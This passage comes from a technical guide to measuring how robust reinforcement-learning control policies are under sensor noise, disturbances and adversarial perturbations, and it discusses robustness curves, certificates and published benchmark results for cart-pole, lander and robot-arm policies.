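A data sheet is a good starting point for choosing the size of a sensor error, but its figures describe different kinds of error. An angle sensor with a resolution of 1 degree rounds every reading, which gives errors of up to half a degree and a standard deviation of about 0.29 degrees. An accuracy of ±1 degree often includes an offset that differs from one unit to the next. The evaluator should draw this offset once per episode and hold it constant. Gyroscope makers often quote noise as a density. A density of 0.01 degrees per second per square root of a hertz gives noise of about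 0.1 degrees per second over a bandwidth of 100 hertz.

Field logs show how an installed sensor behaves after a winter outdoors, whereas the data sheet describes a new sensor in good conditions. If a more accurate instrument recorded the same movement, the evaluator can subtract its readings from the sensor's to get the sensor's error, then measure how large the error gets and how long it lasts. Replaying stretches of the recorded error in the simulator preserves its pattern over time, which a standard deviation alone would lose. However, logs can miss rare events. A fault that never appears in 300 hours of operation could still occur about once every 100 hours.

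The test should go beyond the expected range of disturbances, because a test that stops at the data-sheet value can show that a policy passes but not how close it was to failing. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) started each range at levels where all or most policies succeeded and increased the disturbance until all of them failed.

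Setting limits in physical units keeps them tied to the machine. Many researchers instead set limits on normalised observations, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) did in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Normalisation usually means subtracting each reading's average and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken from the training run. This puts metres and radians on one scale, but it can favour the steadier policy. If the pole's angle had a standard deviation of 2 degrees under one policy and half a degree under another, a limit of 0.05 would allow an error of 0.1 degrees for the first and only 0.025 degrees for the second. To compare them fairly, the evaluator has to express the limit in degrees and use the same one for both.

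### Four algorithms under five waveforms

In an early systematic study, Glossop and colleagues compared disturbances that enter the control loop at different points and have different waveforms. They trained PPO, SAC and two algorithms designed for robustness, RARL and RAP, to balance a cart-pole by pushing the cart with variable force. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains the policy against an opponent that learns to destabilise it. Its extension, RAP, draws the opponent from a population so that the policy does not adapt to just one.

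Training episodes began from random states, but every test episode began from the same state and lasted at most 250 time steps. The researchers ran 25 test episodes per setting. They disturbed the pole, the cart or the observations with white noise, a step disturbance that started early in the episode and stayed on, an impulse lasting two time steps, a sawtooth wave or a triangle wave.

| Waveform | Force on the pole | Force on the cart | Observations |
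|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | All four declined steadily | Small effect; RAP led | Small effect; PPO led at high levels |
| Step | No clear winner; RARL slightly ahead | PPO held to about 5 N; SAC led at low levels but failed early | PPO did best overall |
| Impulse | Abrupt failures; PPO lasted longest | Abrupt failures; RAP failed first | Little effect even at very high levels |
| Sawtooth | All were weak; RARL led at low levels | PPO did best; SAC was notably weaker | All soon fell to near zero |
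| Triangle | Much like sawtooth; SAC slightly worse | Slightly worse than sawtooth | All fell even earlier |

An evaluator who applied only a weak step force to the cart would have chosen SAC. PPO scored slightly lower under that force but stayed close to its ideal score until the force reached about 5 newtons, well above the level at which SAC failed.

The waveform of the perturbation mattered just as much for the observations. All four policies coped with white noise and hardly reacted to two wildly wrong readings, but none could cope with a sawtooth. They would have passed a sensor-noise test that used only white noise, even though they cannot handle a slowly varying sensor error.

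Overall, RARL and RAP did no better than PPO and SAC, despite being trained for robustness. Replays of episodes with a sawtooth force on the cart showed that RARL and RAP failed more often than PPO and SAC. PPO and RAP almost always performed best when trained without white noise, even in noisy tests, and training PPO for longer did not change this.

The supplementary experiments are more favourable to domain randomisation, a method that varies the physical parameters from episode to episode during training. Error here is the root-mean-square distance from the goal. With physical parameters at 1.5 times their normal values, ordinary PPO had an error of 17.3, against 0.18 for PPO trained on the widest range of pole lengths, pole masses and cart masses. Training on this range also cut the error under taps on the pole from 20.6 to 1.5, although no taps occurred in training. In nominal conditions,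 the error rose only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.28. On a harder task, in which a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle, domain randomisation had no clear advantage.

These experiments also show why the evaluator should test intermediate values. Ordinary PPO's error was 17.3 with the parameters at 1.5 times normal but only 6.9 at eight times normal. Testing only the extreme value would have missed the larger error.

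Glossop and colleagues concluded that the policies tolerated disturbances to actions better than disturbances to observations or dynamics. Action and dynamics disturbances can be compared fairly directly, since both are forces measured in newtons. Comparing either with observation disturbances is less secure, because there is no way to convert a radian of angle error into newtons of force on the cart.

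The score in the main experiments has a weakness too. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how close the cart-pole is to its goal and how little force the policy uses. The score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{J_j}{L_j}$$

where $J_j$ is the return of episode $j$, $L_j$ is its length and $N = 25$. Dividing by the length can hide an early fall. A policy that averages 0.90 for all 250 steps scores 0.90. One that averages 0.95 for 20 steps and then drops the pole scores 0.95. If the divisor were always 250, the scores would be 0.90 and 0.076. Many failures clearly did lower the published scores, because a pole that is about to fall is far from its goal, but the score does not reveal how long it stayed up.

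Using a single starting state limits the evidence further. A step or wave perturbation has the same values in every episode, so unless the policy or the simulator adds randomness, all 25 episodes are identical and provide no more evidence than one. Varying the starting state would have shown whether PPO's tolerance of 5 newtons held from others.

### Random or worst-case

Random sampling estimates how often a policy fails, provided the samples resemble real conditions. A worst-case test checks whether any perturbation, however unlikely, within a stated limit makes the policy fail.

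Zhang and colleagues formalised the worst case for observations as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a control task, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The new element is an adversary $\nu$, which replaces each true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, from a permitted set $B(s)$. The set might contain every reading within the sensor's error limits. The policy acts on the false state while the system continues from the true one. The worst-case value of a policy $\pi$ is

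$$\tilde{V}_{\pi}(s) = \min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\; a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t))\right]$$

The minimum is over whole episodes, so the adversary can introduce an error that does no immediate harm if it steers the system to a state where the next error does more damage. In a task with few states, a computer can find this minimum exactly. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the best nominal policy gets no reward against the adversary, while a policy that acts at random still gets some.

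Random noise rarely comes close to the worst case when a policy has many inputs. Suppose the action depends equally on $n$ readings and each may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, all the errors push the action the same way. If the errors are independent and uniform, they mostly cancel, and the worst-case change is $\sqrt{3n}$ times the typical one. This factor is about 7 for a simulated two-legged walker with 17 readings and about 34 for a humanoid with 376. These figures are for a single step, and random noise is even less likely to produce a bad sequence of errors.

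In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026) compared random disturbances with deliberately chosen ones on a simulated lunar lander. They first trained a PPO policy with random disturbances to the external force, thrust direction and engine efficiency. A second network then learned to choose disturbances that increased the landing error. These had to stay within the same limits and could change only a little at each step, as a real fault might develop. The policy coped with random disturbances but landed much less precisely under the chosen sequences.

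The study is preliminary, and its lander receives the current disturbances as part of its observations. A real lander would have to estimate them, so it might well do worse.

Failure under a perturbation found by search is weak evidence of how often a machine will fail in normal use, because ordinary sensor errors are not selected to exploit the policy's weaknesses. Such a failure matters directly if someone could tamper with the sensors. Otherwise, the search supplies candidate perturbations, and an engineer has to judge whether a real fault could produce them.

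### Weak searches

Evaluators usually can't compute the exact worst case for a neural network, so they rely on searches that may miss it. The lowest return a search finds is an upper bound on the true worst-case return. A poor search therefore makes a policy look more robust than it is.

Zhang and colleagues showed this with ordinary PPO policies for three simulated robots. They ran 50 episodes with each method and used the same limit on observation error for each robot. Two of the searches used value estimates, which predict the return that will follow an action or a state.

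| Average return | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Search using value estimates from training | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| Search for the largest change in action | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Search using value estimates learned afterwards | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |

On Walker2d, the two-legged walker, the last search cut the policy's return by 80 per cent, although the policy had seemed very robust under random noise and the first two searches.

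No single search does the most harm to every policy. Mohan and colleagues tested a one-step search and a ten-step search on LunarLander, a simple simulated landing task. The one-step search did more harm to a policy trained with DQN, an algorithm that chooses among a few fixed actions. Averaged over the tested perturbation sizes, that policy kept 79 per cent of its nominal return under the one-step search and 85 per cent under the ten-step search. The ten-step search did more harm to a SAC policy, which kept 59 per cent, compared with 97 per cent under the one-step search.

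*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a much larger discrepancy. Four simulated robots share one PPO policy and must reach their goals on a small grid. With errors of up to 0.20 in each input, a one-step search cut the robots' success rate from 95.8 to 2.5 per cent. A ten-step search with the same limit and five random starting points only cut it to 72.5 per cent. The true worst case is 2.5 per cent or lower, so the ten-step search was far from finding it. An evaluator should run several kinds of search and report the lowest result.

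A policy can also appear robust because it was already poor. Mohan and colleagues trained a PPO policy that scored only 122.5 on LunarLander, against 273.4 for DQN. Small perturbations raised its average return by 28 to 47 per cent, which the researchers attribute to the weak starting point. Their PPO policy for the motorway kept exactly 100 per cent of its return under every search and every filter. A policy that ignored its observations would produce the same result, so the evaluator should check that the policy's actions change when its observations do.

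### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a given limit can change some property of the policy. A certificate for return gives a lower bound on the worst case, so the true worst-case return lies between that bound and the lowest return found by search. Most certificates for neural policies cover single actions rather than return.

For game-playing policies, Zhang and colleagues calculated bounds on the network's outputs and counted as certified the actions that no permitted error could change. If every action in an episode is certified, the perturbed episode is identical to the original and has the same return. If even one action is not certified, the game may move to a state that the original episode never visited, and the certificate does not cover what follows. Certifying 99 per cent of actions therefore does not guarantee 99 per cent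 of the return.

A low certification rate does not prove that a policy is weak either. One policy for the game Pong had a certification rate of zero but kept a perfect score under a ten-step search.

The same paper proves that the lost return is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, but this limit is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward, whereas the discounted return cannot exceed 100 times that reward. If rewards are never negative, the limit is informative only when the perturbation changes the probability of every set of actions by less than about half a percentage point.

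Ahmed used another kind of certificate, randomised smoothing. The method makes many copies of an observation, adds Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common action. This voting procedure is the smoothed policy. If one action wins by a wide margin, a small shift in the observation cannot overturn the vote. The guaranteed radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

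where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added noise, $p_A$ is a cautious estimate of the winning action's share, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With $\sigma = 0.10$ and a share of 92 per cent, $R$ is about 0.14.

Ahmed compared ordinary PPO with policies trained against perturbed observations, with and without an extra training term that enlarges the radius. The worst result is the lowest across 21 combinations of perturbation type and size, each tested over 30 episodes.

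| Training | Success, unperturbed | Worst success, perturbed | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Perturbed observations | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| The same, with the radius term during training | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| The same, with the radius term applied afterwards | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The policy with the largest certified radius performed worst under perturbation and often failed even without it. A policy can have a large radius because its output stays the same under noise, even if that output is wrong.

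The certificate applies to the smoothed policy, but Ahmed's robots use the original network without the vote, because smoothing any of these policies lowered unperturbed success to about 65 per cent. Ahmed acknowledges this and uses the radius only to indicate how smooth the network is.

Even for the smoothed policy, the certified radius is small compared with the test perturbations. The radius limits the combined size of the changes, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Each robot observes 75 inputs, so changing all of them by 0.20 gives a combined size of 1.73. A radius of 0.141 covers a change of only about 0.016 in every input. An evaluator has to check which policy a certificate covers, which property it guarantees, and what its limit is in the units of the actual fault before relying on it.

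### Perturbations outside the training range

Developers often train a policy against perturbations found by search, a method called adversarial training, and then test it with similar ones. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested how such policies cope with other changes, using Atari games in which the policy sees the screen. These were ordinary image changes, such as blur, rotation, altered brightness and a shift of a pixel or two. Korkmaz compared standard training with both SA-DDQN, a version of Zhang and colleagues' method, and RADIAL, which trains with calculated bounds on the effect of small pixel errors.

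The impact of a change is the share of the possible score that the policy loses:

$$I = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{score}_{\text{perturbed}}}{\text{score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{score}_{\min}}$$

An impact of 0 means that the policy loses no performance, and 1 means that it does no better than a fixed minimum score. Korkmaz varied the strength of the changes and found that standard policies withstood several of them better than adversarially trained policies did. Over one range of brightness, the adversarially trained policy failed completely while the standard one was almost unaffected.

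Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training makes policies less robust than ordinary training, but the evidence is mixed. A separate comparison tested six kinds of change at fixed strengths on two games. Of its 36 impact values, 32 were at least 0.95, so the changes were too strong to show differences between the policies. The four exceptions all favoured adversarial training. For example, on BankHeist, blur had an impact of 0.98 on the standard policy and 0.003 on SA-DDQN. Korkmaz's conclusion therefore depends on the tests at varying strength, and those tests support only the narrower claim that resistance to one kind of perturbation may come with greater sensitivity to another.

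Searched perturbations mostly add fine detail to an image, while a brightness change affects broad areas. Korkmaz suggests that training against fine detail may therefore leave a policy more sensitive to broad changes. Korkmaz measures the images rather than the networks and does not establish the cause. The analysis also gives little guidance about robots that receive a few joint angles instead of an image.

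Later work has not settled the question. Gu and colleagues found that both standard and robust algorithms in their collection often performed poorly, even when a disturbance entered at only one point. Ahmed's adversarially trained policies did better than ordinary PPO under both Gaussian sensor noise and errors found by search. But their training penalized reactions to random noise, so the Gaussian noise was not an entirely new kind of change.

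In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) studied the size of perturbations rather than their type. Errors build up over an episode, so a fixed perturbation size in training can be too destructive or too mild. They adjusted the size during training to preserve a chosen share of the achievable return, and the resulting policies tolerated a wider range of sizes without losing nominal performance.

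The lunar lander experiment is the closest recent parallel to Korkmaz's, although it varies the strength of the disturbances rather than their type. The policy that Leiva-Vélez and colleagues trained against the second network landed more precisely under strong disturbances, including some beyond the training limits, but somewhat less precisely under mild ones than the policy trained on random disturbances. A buyer who saw only the severe tests would choose the adversarially trained policy, even if most landings would take place in mild conditions.

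## Plotting and reading a robustness curve

If the evaluator tests the two lunar lander policies at many disturbance strengths and plots the results, the buyer can see how each performs in mild and severe conditions and roughly at what strength one starts to outperform the other.

Such a plot is called a robustness curve. Let $M$ be a number calculated from the recording of one episode, such as the return, or 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. For a policy $\pi$ and a perturbation of size $e$, the metric is the average of $M$ over everything random:

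$$m(\pi, e) = \mathbb{E}\left[M \mid \pi, e\right]$$

The curve plots $m(\pi, e)$ against $e$ for one fixed policy and one kind of perturbation. Its value at $e = 0$ is the nominal performance, so an ordinary benchmark score is a single point on the curve.

### Drawing the curve

The evaluator freezes the policy by fixing the network's weights and any running averages used to normalise observations. If those averages kept updating during the test, the policy would partly adapt to the perturbation.

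The grid of perturbation sizes should include zero, several very small values, the size expected in use, and values large enough to make the policy fail. For noise on the cart-pole's angle reading, a first grid might be 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 degrees. After the first runs, the evaluator adds more sizes in the range where performance falls. The run at zero should use the same test program as the others, because a separate script for the unperturbed case may differ in some small setting.

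The evaluator should use the same starting states and random numbers for every perturbation size. For Gaussian noise, the evaluator can draw one sequence of standard normal values per episode and multiply it by each size in turn. Neighbouring points on the curve then differ because of the perturbation size and not because one set of episodes was easier. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for simulated robot arms, uses perturbation values written to files in advance, about 107,000 entries, and starts every test condition from the same 50 states per task. However, if the shared starting states happen to be easy, every point will be too high, so a smooth curve may still be inaccurate.

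It helps to plot the mean return, a low quantile and the failure rate together. Suppose every episode earns either 1,000 or 0, and the failure rate rises from 8 per cent at one perturbation size to 12 per cent at the next. The mean falls only from 920 to 880, but the 10th percentile falls from 1,000 to 0. A reader might not notice that 12 per cent of episodes now fail if only the mean were plotted, and would think the policy had collapsed if only the percentile were.

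A smooth mean can also hide sudden failures. If a hundred starting states each have a different breaking point, the mean declines gradually even though every episode fails abruptly. Plotting a few episodes separately against perturbation size will show this. The points also need error bars, whose size depends on the number of episodes.

### A weakness that appears only with noise

A system with one state variable shows what a nominal test can miss. Let $x$ be the distance of a cart from its target. At each step the policy moves the cart by $-kx$, and a random disturbance $w$ moves it a little further:

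$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k x_t + w_t = a x_t + w_t, \qquad a = 1 - k$$

One policy has $k = 0.5$, so it removes half of any error at each step and $a = 0.5$. Another has $k = 0.01$, so it removes only 1 per cent and $a = 0.99$. Both are asymptotically stable. If the cart starts at $x = 0$ and there is no noise, it stays there under either policy, so both receive the maximum reward when the reward per step is $1 - x^2$.

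Now let the disturbances be independent, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Squaring both sides and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[x_{t+1}^2] = a^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_t^2] + s^2$$

The cross term disappears because each new disturbance is independent of the current position. In a long episode the mean squared error settles at the value $v$ that satisfies $v = a^2 v + s^2$, which is

$$v = \frac{s^2}{1 - a^2}$$

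This is $1.33\,s^2$ for $a = 0.5$ and $50.3\,s^2$ for $a = 0.99$. The second policy corrects so slowly that the effects of many old disturbances add up. With $s = 0.1$, the average reward per step is 0.99 for the first policy and 0.50 for the second.

Episodes must be long enough for errors to accumulate. Over only 10 steps, the mean squared errors are about $1.3\,s^2$ and $5.2\,s^2$, so the second policy looks 4 times worse instead of 38 times worse.

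Random starting states hardly help. If the cart starts at $x_0$ and no noise follows, its squared errors over a long episode sum to $x_0^2/(1 - a^2)$. With starting values drawn between −0.05 and 0.05, as in Gymnasium's cart-pole, these errors lower the slower policy's return by an average of 0.04 out of 500.

Even an unstable policy can pass the nominal test. With $a = 1.01$, a cart that starts exactly at zero also stays there and earns the maximum. But noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 produces a typical error of about 1 after 500 steps. The grid therefore needs very small perturbation sizes. At large sizes many policies do badly, so the evaluator cannot easily tell an unstable policy from one that is merely sensitive to noise.

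### What the shape can mean

Cui and colleagues provide many robustness curves for nine vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. They kept the tasks and objects the same and changed one property of the robot's hardware or setup at a time, such as the camera's position or the strength of the motors. They varied eleven properties, each at five levels of severity, and ran each model for 500 episodes per condition. The table gives the average success rate over all eleven properties for the eight models that ran every set of tasks, and uses two of the properties to illustrate the levels.

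| Level | Twist of the fixed camera | Error in command strength | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 0% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 2° | 5% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 5° | 10% | 84.5% |
| 3 | 10° | 20% | 76.7% |
| 4 | 15° | 30% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 25° | 50% | 50.9% |

The levels are not evenly spaced, so a curve plotted against level number has a different shape from one plotted against degrees. Physical units such as degrees are safer for the axis. The average also hides large differences between models and tasks.

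A steep drop at the start of the curve suggests weak stability, or a policy that depends on one input being exactly as it was in training. X-VLA had the highest nominal success rate of the nine models, at 97.6 per cent. When the researchers moved the fixed camera 5 degrees around the workspace and slightly nearer or farther away, X-VLA's success fell from 97.8 to 37.6 per cent on one set of tasks but stayed at about 98 per cent on another. The metric can also cause a steep drop. If the reward includes a bonus for staying within a millimetre of the target, harmless vibration will remove the bonus and the curve will drop at once. Plotting the position error alongside the reward shows whether the drop comes from the policy or the metric.

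A cliff is a sudden drop after a fairly level stretch. It often means that the perturbation pushes the system out of the region from which the policy can recover. But a cliff may also appear because the simulator ends an episode at a fixed limit, as in the cart-pole task, or because the perturbation makes the task impossible. To check whether tasks were still possible, Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations under each camera change. A goal object never came into view in 5 per cent of the episodes with a changed camera. This did not explain the worst results, since one model, OpenVLA-OFT, fell to 23 per cent on a set of tasks in which the goal objects were always visible. For commands executed in the wrong direction, they replayed the demonstrations with the exact opposite correction. These replays succeeded 93 to 107 per cent as often as the uncorrected demonstrations did on an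 unperturbed robot, so the tasks were still possible.

The robot's hardware may also limit robustness. In *HLO-AMP* (2026), the success rate of a robot that picks up and carries boxes fell gradually to half its nominal value as the range of box weights grew to three times that used in training. The paper attributes the decline to the limits of the robot's motors. More training would probably not help much in this case, though it might if the robot were failing because it lost its balance.

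A jagged curve usually means too few episodes or different episodes at each perturbation size. When the camera was moved by increasing amounts, the π0 model's success rates on one set of tasks were 93.4, 85.2, 65.0, 43.8 and 48.0 per cent. The last two values each have a standard error of at least 2 percentage points, so the rise between them may be due to chance. But some reversals are real, such as when Glossop and colleagues' ordinary PPO policy had a larger error at 1.5 times the normal physical parameters than at eight times. Repeating the test with new starting states and new noise will show whether a reversal persists.

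The order of the points can also create a jagged line. Cui and colleagues tested control-loop rates of 25, 10, 50, 5 and 100 hertz, labelled levels 1 to 5, on models trained at 20 hertz. Average success fell to 15 per cent at level 4 (5 hertz) and was higher again at level 5 (100 hertz). The researchers say the levels are not in order of difficulty and should be read by their actual rates.

Knowing how much a result changes when nothing relevant has changed is useful. The model NORA does not use the camera on the robot's wrist, so moving that camera should have had no effect, but 30 of 2,000 episodes ended differently from the nominal run. Cui and colleagues did not find the cause, and they do not interpret differences of that size anywhere in the study.

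A flat line may mean that the policy is robust, that the perturbation is too weak, or that the policy ignores the perturbed input. NORA and another model, MolmoAct, had exactly their nominal success rates under noise in the reported position of the arm, because their software never passes that position to the network. The noise also did not affect the arm's low-level controller. When the researchers added it there, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 98 per cent with 5 millimetres of noise to 89 per cent with 10 and 47 per cent with 20. A faulty sensor on a real arm would probably affect both the policy's input and the controller.

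Success can also stay level while another metric gets worse. In *HLO-AMP*, the robot kept 98 per cent of its nominal success when the box was pushed three times as hard as in training. The share of episodes with a dropped box rose from 26.8 to 29.1 per cent, but the robot could often pick the box up again in time. If a drop could damage the contents, as with glassware, the evaluator should plot drops too.

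Crossing curves suggest that one policy performs better in mild conditions and the other in severe ones. In Cui and colleagues' tests, a model called π0.5 ranked first on all four sets of tasks at level 3, but Cosmos Policy ranked first on two of them at level 4. A crossing can also occur by chance. On one of those two sets, π0.5 kept its level 3 lead in only 65 per cent of random resamplings of the tasks.

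The curves of two policies can also separate widely under perturbation even when their nominal results are close. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, tested robot policies under three strengths of lighting change. On the Toggle Part task, two policies succeeded in 85 and 79 per cent of nominal episodes. Under the strongest lighting change, one still succeeded in 83 per cent and the other in 11 per cent.

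### Reducing a curve to one number

An evaluator with many policies will want to summarise each curve, but different summaries can rank the same policies differently. Suppose two policies earn these average returns under increasing sensor noise:

| Noise | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 950 | 945 | 930 | 500 | 200 |
| Policy B | 945 | 930 | 900 | 850 | 780 |

A is slightly better up to 0.2 and much worse from 0.3. With straight lines between the points, the curves cross at about 0.21.

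| Summary | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised area, 0 to 0.4 | 738 | 886 |
| Normalised area, 0 to 0.2 | 943 | 926 |
| Tolerance at 90% of own nominal return | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Slope between 0 and 0.1, per unit of noise | −50 | −150 |

The normalised area is the average height of the curve over the tested range:

$$\bar{m}(\pi) = \frac{1}{e_{\max}} \int_0^{e_{\max}} m(\pi, e)\, de$$

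The evaluator joins the points with straight lines and calculates the area underneath. For A over the full range, the area is $(950/2 + 945 + 930 + 500 + 200/2)/4 = 737.5$.

The main weakness of the area under the curve is that it depends on where the evaluator stops. B scores higher if the test runs to 0.4, but A scores higher if it stops at 0.2. MetaFine's *Perception*, a page in the user guide to Xu and colleagues' test software, gives a sample policy score of 0.74 for camera movements of up to 15 centimetres and another of 0.71 for movements of up to 20 centimetres. According to the guide, dividing by the range makes scores comparable across kinds of perturbation. This is true only if the ranges are equally demanding, and 15 centimetres of camera movement and 20 degrees of rotation may not be equally severe.

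The area also gives every perturbation size equal weight. Suppose the noise is usually 0.1 and occasionally 0.4. A then has a higher average return than B only if fewer than about 2.5 per cent of episodes have the stronger noise. When the evaluator knows roughly how often each size occurs, an average weighted by those frequencies is more useful than the plain area.

The area under the curve also doesn't show whether success drops suddenly. MetaFine's guide says that a score of 0.5 means a linear decline, but a policy that always succeeds up to the middle of the perturbation range and always fails beyond it also scores 0.5. The guide does warn that a policy with a high area can still be fragile, and it recommends looking at the individual points. It adds that multiplying good scores for separate perturbations overestimates how well a policy handles several at once.

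Tolerance is the largest perturbation size up to which the policy still meets a stated requirement. It is the easiest summary to compare with a data sheet, but it doesn't describe performance at larger sizes. It also depends on the grid spacing. A's tolerance of 0.22 assumes that its return falls in a straight line from 930 at 0.2 to 500 at 0.3. If the return instead drops sharply, the tolerance could be anywhere between those sizes, so an evaluator should test a few more sizes in that interval. If the evaluator reports only sizes actually tested, both policies have a tolerance of 0.2, because B's return of 850 at 0.3 is just below its required 850.5.

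The choice of requirement can change which policy tolerates more perturbation. With a fixed bar of 900, A's tolerance is about 0.21 and B's is 0.20. With a fixed bar of 800, they are about 0.23 and 0.37. Setting the bar at a percentage of each policy's nominal score gives a weaker policy a lower bar. Cui and colleagues calculated tolerances both ways, and the order of two models reversed when they moved and turned the robot's base. With a bar of 80 per cent success, OFT-Plus tolerated 2 centimetres and MolmoAct 1. With a bar of 90 per cent of nominal success, OFT-Plus tolerated 1 centimetre and MolmoAct 2. OFT-Plus succeeded in 97.0 per cent of nominal episodes and had to stay above 87.3 per cent, while MolmoAct started at 84.5 per cent and had to stay above only 76.1. MolmoAct's result was within 2 percentage points of the bar, so a repeat of the test might change it. A fixed bar is usually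 right for a deployment decision, because a customer needs the robot to succeed, regardless of how much of its original performance remains.

The slope at zero shows how quickly performance changes under very small perturbations. In the example, B declines three times as fast as A at first. Extending A's initial slope would predict a return of 930 at noise 0.4, but the actual return is 200. The slope is also hard to measure because it depends on a small difference between two noisy averages, which for A is only 5 points.

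The choice of metric can make the slope zero at $s = 0$. In the one-variable system, the average reward is $1 - 1.33\,s^2$ for one policy and $1 - 50.3\,s^2$ for the other. Both curves are flat at $s = 0$ and then fall at very different rates. If the evaluator plots the root-mean-square error instead, the slopes are 1.15 and 7.09. For a reward that falls with the square of the error, plotting it against $s^2$ gives straight lines whose slopes can be compared.

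### The worst case on a grid of two parameters

A single curve varies one thing, but a real robot may be heavier than expected and also on a slippery floor. In Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, the summary for such cases is ρ-robustness. The evaluator makes a square grid of test environments with the nominal one at the centre, changing one parameter along the rows and the other along the columns. The distance $\rho$ of an environment from the centre is the larger of its row distance and its column distance, counted in grid steps. Then

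$$\rho\text{-robustness}(\pi) = \min_{(i,j)\,\in\,G_\rho} m(\pi, e_{ij})$$

where $G_\rho$ contains the environments at distance exactly $\rho$ and $m$ is the average return in each. Plotting this minimum against $\rho$ gives a curve of the worst average on each square ring.

Chen and colleagues used a robustness curve to compare ordinary PPO with PPO-PGDLC, a version that trains against nearby states with low predicted returns and discourages abrupt changes in those predictions. For the cart-pole, they multiplied mass and friction by factors between 0.2 and 1.8, in an 11 by 11 grid, and averaged the results over four training seeds. On the outer ring of the grid, the worst average return was 223 for PPO and 357 for the best PPO-PGDLC setting. Both scored 498 at the centre, where mass and friction were unchanged. Another PPO-PGDLC setting scored only 143 on the outer ring, so the advantage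 depends on the setting.

A heat map of the full grid shows which change lowered performance, which the minimum alone cannot show. The algorithms differed mainly when the masses were about half their normal values or less, so there is little reason on this evidence to prefer PPO-PGDLC for a cart that can only become heavier.

The size of a grid step is also arbitrary. In a test on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, one step of mass was 1.5 kilograms, and one step of friction was a 20 per cent reduction in one direction or a 50 per cent increase in the other. Different step sizes would put different environments on the same ring.

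Each ring excludes the environments inside it, so the worst case can appear to improve with distance. For another variant of PPO on the Ant robot, the average return was 5,554 at the centre, but the lowest of the eight averages on the first ring was 5,801. To find the worst result within a given distance, an evaluator should take the minimum over the ring at that distance and everything inside it.

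The Go2 results also contain a real pair of crossing curves. These are for a bounding gait, with 25 episodes per environment.

| ρ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11.3 | 11.2 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| PPO-PGDLC, one setting | 14.2 | 13.6 | 11.6 | 3.1 |

Chen and colleagues call this setting the best for bounding, and it leads on three of the four distances and has a higher normalised area (11.3 against 10.6). But on the outer ring its worst average is about a third of PPO's. If the robot might have to work under those conditions, choosing by area would give the wrong policy.

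### Matching the test protocols

Two curves are comparable only if they come from tests with the same success criterion, episode length, starting states, type of noise and units. *MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of how easily these conditions can differ. The benchmark has 22 tasks for a simulated human body with 416 muscles. It tests each policy with noise in the muscle commands, noise in the observations, and random changes to the strength of each muscle, then averages the normalised areas under the success curves.

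Two algorithms designed for muscle control did best. DynSyn-SAC had the higher average success rate and DepRL the higher average area.

| | DynSyn-SAC | DepRL |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 52.0% | 48.4% |
| Area, command noise | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Area, observation noise | 43.4 | 38.1 |
| Area, muscle strength | 34.8 | 39.8 |
| Average area | 41.6 | 43.7 |

DepRL's lead in average area comes from two of the three perturbations; DynSyn-SAC is ahead on the third, observation noise. The figures have no error bars, so the small difference between the averages is weak evidence for either algorithm.

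Ou and colleagues measured the success rate in the training environment, which has some noise of its own, but the curves start from a separate test with the added noise set to zero. The success rate is therefore not the first point on the curve, and dividing the average area by it is not a valid way to measure robustness. This calculation would also rank ordinary PPO first, with 93 per cent of its success retained, although it succeeded in only 3.4 per cent of episodes.

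When Ou and colleagues compared DepRL with MuscleMimic, a policy that imitates recorded human movement, they also used an easier success criterion for jumping than in the main benchmark. The same criterion applied to both policies, so the comparison is fair, but DepRL's jumping curve cannot be compared with its results in the main benchmark. Ou and colleagues state this and leave the comparison out of the overall scores.

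On stairs, MuscleMimic failed in every episode at every perturbation size, including zero. Without the point at zero, a reader could have blamed the changes in muscle strength for failures that occurred even without them.

### Controllers that match the return and then fall

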